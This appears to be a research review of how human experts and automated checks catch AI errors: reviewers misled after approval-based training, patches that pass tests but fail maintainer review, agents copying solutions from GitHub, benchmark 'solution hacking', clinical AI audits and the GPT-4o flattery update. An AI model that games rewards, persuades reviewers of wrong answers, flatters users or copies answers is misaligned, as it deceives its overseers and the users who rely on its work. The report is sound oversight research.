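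The critique has limits that its authors admit. They reran only one of the three set-ups and recruited no human reviewers, so they measured what happened to the reward and to accuracy, not whether people were fooled. For programming, they only inspected the code and data. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the authors would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result.

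In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say the flawed reward was deliberate. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a real person, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. They add that training software often cuts long texts, and that they never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions none of these choices.

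The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the main model. Hurried raters are common, but a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it see the document. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, at least for reading tasks, and it doesn't show that 24 points is the usual size of the effect.

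The critique does not undermine the measurements of the reviewers, however. They accepted far more of the wrong answers after the model's training than before, whatever produced those answers. This is the more useful finding for auditors, who often don't know how a developer trained the model they are auditing. The programming result looks like the more reliable of the two, though it rests on ten students. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more skilled reviewers would have accepted fewer wrong answers, and none of their reviewers had the expertise of a senior engineer or a hospital consultant.

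### How much of it is haste

The reading passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (word fragments that language models process), or nearly 4,000 words, which take about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. Reviewers with three minutes had to search for the relevant lines or rely on the ones the model chose to quote, and selective quotation works best on readers who are this short of time. The programming limit was also tight. The average review took 540 seconds before training and 558 after, out of a possible 600, so many reviewers must have run out of time. But Wen and colleagues used the same limits before and after training, so haste can't by itself explain why the false approval rate rose, though it can explain why the rate was high to begin with. Training that rewards persuasion may still mostly mislead people who are in a hurry.

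None of these studies varied the time limit, which would be the obvious way to measure how much extra time helps. Results from the *BMJ* reviewers, who had nearly two hours for each paper, suggest that time alone does not keep reviewers from missing errors.

A study of scientists checking answers about their own papers supports the same conclusion. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, recruited ten scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center with between 10 and 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and composed 12 questions about them, so they were extremely well placed to judge the answers. An AI system built on a small open model answered the questions from the text of the papers. In a two-hour session, each scientist first commented freely on the answers, then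 reviewed them again with a checklist of known error types.

| Error in the AI system's answers | Scientists who noticed it unprompted | Scientists who identified it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out a whole relevant section | 4 | 1 |
| Left out a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Answered a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Made up details of a citation | 1 | 8 |

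These counts aren't detection rates, because nobody planted the errors and not every scientist's answers contained all of them. A low number in the last column can mean that most scientists had already raised the point. In the bottom row, the one scientist who noticed an invented citation detail without help did so by chance, after spotting a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight scientists identified the problem (the paper's discussion names only five). They had the knowledge and time to find it without the checklist but hadn't thought to look.

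A checklist helped much less with errors of understanding, since the scientists were already finding those. People who know a subject check whether an answer makes sense in terms of the subject, and a made-up page number or journal title passes that check.

### What gets through

Omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. The AI-drafted reply about the child with ketoacidosis gave generic advice on stomach viruses, which may have been sound for a child who had one. But it never raised the possibility of an emergency, and a doctor had to think of that independently. The NASA scientists noticed many omissions, but they had written the papers. One worried that a reader who had not read a paper closely would be unable to tell that an answer had skipped part of it.

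Even a small omission can matter. When asked how engineers had tested some microphones before using them, the system correctly named the four properties they measured but left out the frequency and sound level they used for calibration, which made the description misleading. A non-specialist would probably have accepted it as complete.

Answering a related question instead of the one asked is an error similar to omission. One scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, which are components that bend light with fine surface patterns, and got an account of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked." This habit is useful to a model rewarded for approval, because every sentence passes a fact check.

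When code is subtly wrong, the reviewer's main weakness is the choice of tests. The programming students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues tried small, simple inputs and avoided large numbers or long strings, where many faulty programs break. They did have some doubts, and mostly gave 75% confidence, not 100%, to the wrong programs they newly approved after the model was trained. The payment scheme discouraged people from answering "50%", so these figures aren't true probabilities, but an audit that recorded confidence could send the less confident approvals for a second review. That would have helped less on the reading task, where training the model increased the number of wrong answers that reviewers accepted with full confidence.

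The experiments provide very little evidence on whether reviewers catch right answers with bad reasoning. The reviewers in the reading experiment only had to decide which of two answers was correct, and a lucky guess earned full credit. A model that almost always gives the same letter, as in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, will be right about half the time on a balanced set of questions, with an argument made up to fit its answer. Approving one of these correct answers is not an error under the experiment's scoring, but it would be in an audit meant to find out whether the model can be trusted on the next question. To catch these cases, reviewers have to grade the reasoning separately from the conclusion.

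### Invented citations at conferences

Peer review at AI conferences provides a test, outside the laboratory, of whether experts catch made-up sources. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 AI-generated citations to nonexistent works in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a prestigious AI conference. Those papers were about 1% of the conference's accepted papers, and three to five researchers had reviewed each one.

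The numbers match a list published by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and gains customers from findings like this. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research and therefore hallucinated references are…* (2026) quotes the NeurIPS board's response. The board had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. It said that working out what the findings imply would take much more effort, and that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, this did not necessarily invalidate their content.

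The true share may be higher than 1%. Researchers looked up the references of accepted papers in several databases and searched the web for any they could not match. They estimate that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS in 2025 had at least two references that probably do not exist. They got a similar figure for USENIX Security, a computer security conference, and found references that were likely invented even in award-winning papers. The rate per reference was usually below 1%, but a conference publishes a great many references.

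The problem continued in 2026. ACL (2026), a leading conference on language technology, reported that its final checks found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. Its reviewers had caught many other cases earlier, and the conference rejected those submissions. Nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how many cases the reviewers caught and how many are still undiscovered.

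The comparison with an audit is also imperfect. People wrote these papers with some help from AI, and the reviewers' main job was to judge the research. A reviewer with a stack of papers has little reason to look up every reference, even when told to flag hallucinations. An auditor grading a legal brief or a medical summary has a much stronger reason to do so, but may have the same habit of skipping the references to get to the argument.

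Of all the errors in these studies, a reference to a paper that doesn't exist is probably the easiest to confirm, because it takes a search and no expertise. Conferences have started to make this a separate check. The head of GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that ICLR, another large AI conference, had hired the company to check future submissions for made-up citations while reviewers evaluate them.

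## Experts re-grading work that an automated check had passed

Researchers can test an automated check by asking experts whether work it passed deserved to pass. In March 2026, METR did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model gets a description and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Software then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. The patch has to pass all of these tests, which the model never sees.

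### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, covering 95 problems. According to the counts for the five models, 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The other 31 were probably patches that had failed the tests and that the maintainers reviewed in a pilot and a later check.

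The maintainers worked on GitHub, the website where they normally review code, and were instructed to treat each patch like any other. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated on a scale from 0 to 100% how far along the patch was towards being acceptable. Nobody told them who or what had written a patch, though METR concedes that they may sometimes have guessed, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns.

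The review was more lenient than usual. The maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, because nobody had properly asked the models to write any. They were also told that the patches had passed automated tests, since they couldn't run the projects' usual checks on such old code. Knowing this probably made them more willing to accept the patches, if it affected them at all.

LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that experts rejected between half and two-thirds of the patches that had passed the automated check, depending on the model.

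### The control sample

Some of those rejections may be due more to strict maintainers than to bad patches. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 randomly chosen human-written patches from the original fixes for the same problems, all of which the projects had accepted. The maintainers knew that some patches were written by people, but not which ones or that these were the original fixes. They accepted 68% of the human-written patches.

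METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted the human patches. In its example, a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

The maintainers' scores averaged 34.9 percentage points below the automated scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below (standard error 2.7) after it. The average scores in the second row of the table are derived from these two gaps. A patch that failed the tests counts as a rejection.

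| | Automated tests | Maintainers | Maintainers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI patches, average of five models | about 58% | about 23% | about 33% |

Without the control sample, readers would have mistaken nearly 11 percentage points of the maintainers' strictness for bad work by the models. Even after this adjustment, the figures imply that about 42% of the AI patches that passed the tests should not have passed, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

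The adjustment is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose the maintainers read all of a model's patches and reject 66% of them. Their false alarm rate, measured on the human patches, is 32%. If they catch every bad patch, then (0.66 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32), or 50%, of the model's patches are bad, the same answer as before. METR's method therefore assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they caught only 90% of the bad patches, 59% of the model's patches would be bad and its adjusted score would be 41%. The human patches can't show how many bad patches the maintainers missed.

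Forty-seven patches is also a small sample. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score for the model in the example could be as high as 63% or as low as 43%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as strict with good AI patches as with good human ones. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and approved them for that reason. If so, maintainers are normally stricter than the 68% suggests, and the models' adjusted scores should be higher. The comparison is also uneven because human patches had often been revised in response to comments before a project accepted them, while the models had a single attempt.

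### Poor style or an unfixed problem

The maintainers chose among three main reasons for a rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the problem. METR charts the split for each model but gives no overall percentages. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors.

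The mix of failures changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches had not fixed the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would once have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models in that respect.

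Rejections for quality are partly a matter of taste. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul told LeadDev that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". In one comparison, METR counted a patch as a success if maintainers judged it at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. This is a fairly low bar, since about 85% of the human patches cleared it. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so strictness about finishing touches seems to account for some of the gap, but most of it remains.

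Bad style doesn't count as reward gaming here, because the tests were never meant to measure it. Gaming might explain some of the patches that passed the tests but left the problem unfixed, or fixed it by breaking something else. Many of these patches probably didn't involve gaming, though. The models couldn't see the tests, so they couldn't write code to fit them the way the Codex agent did with its table of stored compiler outputs. An incomplete fix can also pass by luck if the tests cover too little, and the maintainers' categories don't distinguish luck from gaming. The 24 points therefore measure how much the tests overstate the models' work, and gaming could account for only a small part of that.

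### How far the result carries

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can respond to a reviewer's comments. Better prompts would probably have fixed many of the quality problems. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, and the maintainers judged old problems without their usual tools. Their standards may also change as agents write more of the code.

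The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The study gives only weak evidence that the gap between automated scores and maintainers' scores is growing. Automated scores rose about 9.6 points a year faster, but this difference is not significant at the 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release.

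The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Because one maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, the data can't show whether pytest's tests are unusually weak or the maintainer is unusually demanding. An auditor who wants to compare subjects or departments needs several reviewers in each, or a control sample big enough to measure how demanding each reviewer is.

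METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to go into the project. Of the four that had passed, one had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, and all lacked adequate tests. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

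The staff knew they were reading a model's work and did not grade a control sample of human patches the same way, so it is hard to tell how much of the zero result came from their strictness. The tasks were also much bigger, with original human patches that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

The earlier study did look for gaming, and found a kind that no maintainer would notice in a patch. In several runs, the agent had found the human developers' solution on GitHub, where the projects are public. METR excluded those runs, checked every other run on the same tasks, and found a few more cases. A copied solution passes the tests and should also satisfy a maintainer, since the project has already accepted it, but the copying is visible in the record of the agent's actions.

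### Tests that reject good work

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as bad. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches on 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on one problem (3.7%). Correcting for this hardly changed the results. But the 31 patches were not a random sample, and with only 27 problems the true share could be as high as 19%. About 42% of the models' attempts failed the tests, so if the true share were 19%, the 24-point gap would shrink by at least 8 points.

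OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem separately, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a model that fixes the problem but gives its function another name fails immediately.

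The 59.4% comes from a targeted sample of problems that a good model kept failing, which are the most likely to have unfair tests. The faulty problems the engineers found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, while Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. OpenAI has an interest in finding unfair tests because they lower its own models' scores, but its engineers' evidence is specific enough for other people to check.

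The results from METR and OpenAI can be reconciled because the two reviews asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers checked whether particular patches that had failed were correct. A model can write an incorrect patch for a problem that has unfair tests, so faulty tests may be common even if few of the rejected patches are correct.

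OpenAI told developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, five engineers reviewed each one, and they judged 249 to be broken. Some tests were too strict, as before. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, though, the fault the engineers chose most often was that the tests were too thin to catch an incomplete fix. AI agents that inspected the same tasks under a researcher's supervision put this figure at 4.1%.

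The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at most 70 points of that score can come from sound tasks, and at least 10 must come from broken ones. Tests that check too little could explain some of those passes. Models may also have known about requirements that the descriptions left out. On the older benchmark, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible as written. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

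All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's original fixes or the exact wording of some problems, so this material was evidently in their training data. A model that reproduces a memorized fix earns the score without doing the problem-solving that the benchmark is meant to measure. An expert who reads only the finished patch will probably approve it, as with the solutions copied from GitHub.

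### Writing the experts' standards down first

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into the automated check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-task benchmark published in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the criteria a patch has to meet. Ordinary tests check the criteria they can, and an AI grader judges matters such as readability.

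Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that the maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. The blockers include whether the code works and whether the patch changes unrelated files. One check runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code. The tests must fail there, because a test that passes hasn't detected the fault.

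Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad patch, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author then writes a correct patch that differs from the standard solution, to make sure the criteria accept it, and four patches meant to score at different levels. Cognition also uses Devin to look for ways of cheating. These steps address both kinds of mistake that OpenAI's engineers found in older tests, and are worth copying when writing grading criteria for an audit.

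Claude Opus 4.8 did best in June, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Low scores like these don't show that the models were gaming anything. One task required sending all of a program's warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The program still behaves correctly, but the patch would cause trouble if someone later changed where warnings go, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

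Cognition's claims for the benchmark deserve some caution. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes Devin's customers as ranging from young companies to Fortune 500 firms, so Cognition has a commercial reason to present itself as an authority on production-ready code. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking the grading. Its announcement first describes 81% as the reduction in wrongly approved patches compared with SWE-bench Pro, and later as the reduction in both kinds of mistakes compared with other leading benchmarks.

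FrontierCode grades models' patches using criteria that maintainers set in advance. No maintainer reads the patches, so the benchmark can miss a fault that none of them thought of. A developer who trained a model on the criteria would still be training it on a proxy, though a much better one than a handful of unit tests. Cognition has already had to add a rule in version 1.1 that gives zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a source that contains the solution (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

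### Right answers without the reasoning

Science benchmarks have a similar weakness, because most check only the final answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked experts to read the models' reasoning. They call it "solution hacking" when a model reaches a correct answer through a shortcut instead of the reasoning the question is meant to test.

Under their guidelines, the experts judge a shortcut by whether it replaces a step essential to what the question tests, whether it avoids the skill in question or uses it legitimately, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that a guess fits some of the facts. A solution can differ from the official one without being a shortcut, and the same technique may be acceptable in one case but not in another. For example, trying out candidate answers is fine if the solver covers every possibility.

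Two chemistry solutions illustrate this. In one, a model identifying a metal salt derived an equation from the data, tried iron, checked it against all the stated facts, and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. In the other, a model identifying a thallium salt recalled thallium sulphate, checked that it is 81% thallium by mass, as the question required, and stopped. It had no grounds for excluding the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%) because it never calculated their thallium content.

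Twenty-one annotators with PhD-level expertise (eight in mathematics, seven in physics and six in chemistry) labelled 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written for hard problems. The annotators did not know which model had written a solution or how an earlier AI grader had judged it. They classified 35.2% of the solutions as shortcuts (45.9% in mathematics, 26.5% in physics and 33.0% in chemistry). The paper's error counts imply that the overall figure is 103 out of 293, so seven solutions seem to have no usable label.

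These percentages are not estimates of how often the models take shortcuts, because Ren and colleagues included extra solutions that the AI grader had flagged so that the experts would see enough shortcuts. Of the 300 solutions, the grader had flagged 107 and passed 193. An appendix corrects for the extra flagged solutions by weighting the two groups, as in the hospital example. In physics, the grader had flagged about 13% of the three models' solutions in the wider collection. The experts confirmed 54% of the flagged solutions in their sample and found shortcuts in 17% of those that the grader had passed. The estimated shortcut rate in physics is therefore 0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87%, or about 22%. Roughly two-thirds of those shortcuts are in solutions that the grader passed.

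| | Share of the experts' sample | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.9% | about 37% |
| Physics | 26.5% | about 22% |
| Chemistry | 33.0% | about 38% |

Taking extra flagged solutions should make the sample look worse than the whole, but the chemistry figure goes up because the AI grader was poor at chemistry. The experts confirmed fewer than half of its flags and found shortcuts in 30% of the solutions it had passed. The correction also starts from a separate estimate for each model, based on only about 33 solutions, so the chemistry figure in particular is rough.

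Only one expert labelled each solution. The annotators rechecked their own labels, which catches slips but doesn't measure agreement between experts. That agreement is unknown, though it was unlikely to be perfect because the experts marked some cases as borderline. It is also unclear whether all 300 solutions had correct answers. The definition requires a correct answer, but the paper's general shortcut rates include wrong ones. An AI grader built with the experts' labels produced the figures for correct answers alone, flagging between 8.2% and 44.1% of them, depending on the model.

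The experts also found that about 3% of the problems they saw had a wrong reference answer or were impossible as stated.

The experts could be very thorough. One model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The AI grader accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1,867 and so is not prime.

### Which shortcuts are gaming

On a literal reading, these shortcuts are all reward gaming, because the benchmark is meant to measure reasoning and the model scores points without it. But experts auditing real use have to consider what the user wanted, and that changes the verdict in some cases.

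In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. It calculated that the primes must be near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around there, and multiplied sets of candidates until one matched. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because the search replaces the number theory that the question was meant to test, and they say that the model only confirmed a match. However, a whole number can be broken down into primes in only one way, so if the six numbers are prime and their product is right, the match is a proof, and the answer would satisfy someone who needed the primes.

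The thallium answer is different, because a user who relied on it would be relying on a lucky guess. The same is true of the answer to a problem about the longest possible tour of points on a circle, where the model gave a formula that it called "known" and had checked on three small cases. Both answers are much closer to gaming, because the working makes a guess look like a derivation.

Searches like the one for the primes seem to be uncommon. Among 67 solutions that both an expert and the first AI grader called shortcuts, the experts classed 35 as guesses at an answer, a formula or a pattern, and only five as numerical searches or trials of many candidates. The other 27 included unsupported claims and cases where the model replaced the problem with an easier one without saying so. This suggests that most of the shortcuts would matter to a user, although the 67 exclude every case that the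 AI grader missed.

It is less clear that training on scores taught the models to do this. Weaker models took more shortcuts. The AI grader flagged 60.4% of solutions by OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.5. GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to a correct answer only 7% of the time, so they look more like signs of a model struggling with the problem than a learned exploit. For Claude Opus 4.7, however, shortcuts were slightly more likely than proper derivations to produce a correct answer, so training that rewarded correct answers would not have discouraged them.

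Ren and colleagues also told three models not to take shortcuts and let them say when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Much of the lost accuracy had come from correct answers that weren't properly derived.

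## Audits of live outputs by developers and the organisations that use the models

Unlike benchmark problems, live outputs have no reference answers, and someone may have acted on a model's advice about a patient before an auditor reads it. Auditors therefore have to decide whether the experts should grade the model's output, the decision a person made after seeing it, or what happened to the patient. Researchers have tried all three on the same AI tool at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi.

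### One tool in Kenya, four reviews

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. The tool, AI Consult, looks for mistakes in the officer's notes. At first, officers had to press a button to get its comments. Since January 2025 it has read the notes automatically, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and shown a green, yellow or red signal. An officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

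*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports Penda's own audit of the tool and a larger study with OpenAI. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues) reports a review by a panel of physicians, and *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial.

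| When | Who graded | What they graded | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, early in the tool's use | Penda's quality team | 100 random cases, with the tool's comments | No harmful advice |
| July–September 2024 | Panel of physicians | 1,469 records | Harmful advice in 7.8% |
| January–April 2025 | 108 doctors chosen by OpenAI | 5,666 random visits | 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool |
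| April–July 2025 | Six Kenyan family doctors | 1,000 red alerts, 2,000 visit records and reported treatment failures | 4.2% of alerts unsafe or inappropriate, better notes, no clear change in failures |

Penda's team found nothing harmful, but the physicians found harmful advice in 115 records. Both groups were apparently reading comments from the first version of the tool. If they had read similar cases and applied the same standard, Penda's team would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding no harm in the 99 cases it could grade. The groups may have defined "harmful" differently, or Penda's staff may have judged their own product more leniently. These explanations are likelier than a change in the tool between the reviews.

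The physicians also judged that the tool's advice followed local guidelines in all but 14 records, so the advice in at least 101 of the 115 records with harmful advice must have followed them. Reviewers who checked the advice only against the guidelines would have approved those records.

The study with OpenAI had a stronger design for measuring error. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its officers and ran it silently for the others. The doctors graded the officers' notes without knowing that the study involved AI. The paper's figures imply that they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But they did not grade the tool's comments, so they would have missed any bad advice that an officer ignored.

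Notes are also only a proxy for care. Penda's managers tracked how often each officer finished a visit with a red alert still showing, and told officers how they ranked against their colleagues. An officer can clear an alert by treating the patient differently or just by writing a fuller note. Among officers who saw the alerts, the share of visits ending in red fell to about 20%, compared with 40% for the others, but the doctors found only 13% fewer treatment errors. The comparison is rough because an alert could concern any part of the visit, not just treatment.

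AI models that graded visit records for the same study flagged 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. Korom and colleagues suggest that this larger effect could be a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. The officers with the tool had spent weeks getting a language model to approve their notes, so another language model might well rate those notes higher.

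The later trial tracked patient outcomes. Its panel rated the notes clearly better when officers had the tool, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had it and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, though not significantly. The researchers planned the trial's size to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The officers may have improved their care a little, or mostly their notes. Comparing some of the notes with recordings of the visits would help to tell which.

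The trial's panel graded the tool's comments directly, but only those that came with a red alert, so its grades don't cover visits that needed an alert and didn't get one. In the study with OpenAI, the doctors found a treatment error in 34% of the visits that the tool had marked green. Penda learned of a few such cases only because staff reported a safety problem. In one, a patient in early pregnancy got a drug that is unsafe at that stage, and AI Consult had not suggested a safer one.

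### Grading the disagreements in virtual urgent care

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined a virtual urgent care clinic that the company K Health runs with the hospital group Cedars-Sinai. The graders in this study had something closer to a recording. Patients answer about 25 questions in a chat, the system suggests a diagnosis and treatment, and a doctor then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. The system combines conventional prediction models with rules from clinical guidelines and is not a language model, so the study is more useful here for its method than for its scores.

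The sample came from 461 visits in the summer of 2024. Graders reviewed all 199 visits in which the doctor departed from the system's recommendation and a random 85 of the 262 in which the two agreed. The analysis weighted those 85 to represent all 262. At least two of four experienced doctors graded each case, using the patient's answers and a transcript of the video call. They rated the system's recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the treating doctors' decisions optimal in 67%. They considered 2.8% of the system's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful.

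Grading only the disagreements would have taken less work, but it would have missed any error that the doctor and the system shared. The doctors could scroll down to see the system's suggestions, so some may have copied a mistake. In about 5% of visits, the graders gave the system and the doctor the same bad mark, either "inadequate" or "potentially harmful".

The comparison between the system and the doctors is less convincing. The graders knew which recommendation came from the software, K Health paid for the study, and K Health employees took part in the grading. The top mark also required treatment that followed the guidelines, and K Health had built guidelines into the system. The graders could allow for context, such as a patient's travel plans, but the scale still favoured what the system was designed to do. The study also left out 133 visits in which the system withheld advice because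 its confidence was too low.

This design was good at finding errors, and auditors could have used the transcripts to spot advice that ignored what a patient said during the call. Reward gaming was less likely here because K Health trained the system on past medical records rather than on anyone's approval of its advice.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then renew the prescription or pass the patient to a doctor who works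 for Doctronic's telehealth service.

Doctors are meant to review every renewal at first and far fewer later, but published accounts of the rule differ. Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and 10% of interactions after that. According to Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, the contract has doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals go to a pharmacy and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, followed by a monthly review. Under that version, the first stage would cover only 250 patients across 192 drugs, and so very few cases of most drugs.

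Even if doctors checked 250 renewals in one category, found no errors and never missed one, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Checking 10% of later cases would add little protection against rare mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, doctors would read 100 of every 1,000 renewals and have about a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one.

In May, Utah released results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. This means the doctors disagreed with a recommendation to renew in about 6% of all cases. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI escalated the other 28% of cases to a doctor.

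These reviewers all worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The company could also raise the agreement rate by having the AI escalate more of the difficult cases, which would not improve its judgment. An auditor would want to know how often the AI escalated cases unnecessarily and how often its recommendations were wrong.

Members of Utah's medical licensing board said they were "blindsided" by the pilot, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The board asked the state to suspend it. Utah's AI office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing every recommendation. The office has since started an independent review. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

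While doctors read every recommendation, no bad renewal goes unreviewed. In the later phases, they will read only a sample, so some bad renewals could be missed. By then Doctronic may also have changed the system, and the doctors' verdicts on the first few hundred cases would apply to an older version. If the company used those verdicts to improve the AI, it would be training on its reviewers' approval, which creates a risk of reward gaming.

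### When users' approval outweighed the testers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The update's training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so a flattering answer could score well without being useful.

OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the results of its standard tests looked good, and the users who had tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model anyway and later said this was the wrong decision.

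The testers had noticed something that the scores did not measure, but they had only their impressions as evidence. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at the time. If the testers had used written criteria to grade a random set of answers from the old and new models, they could have reported how often each model flattered users. Users' approval would still have favoured the new model, but the company would have had to explain why it was ignoring a measured increase in flattery.

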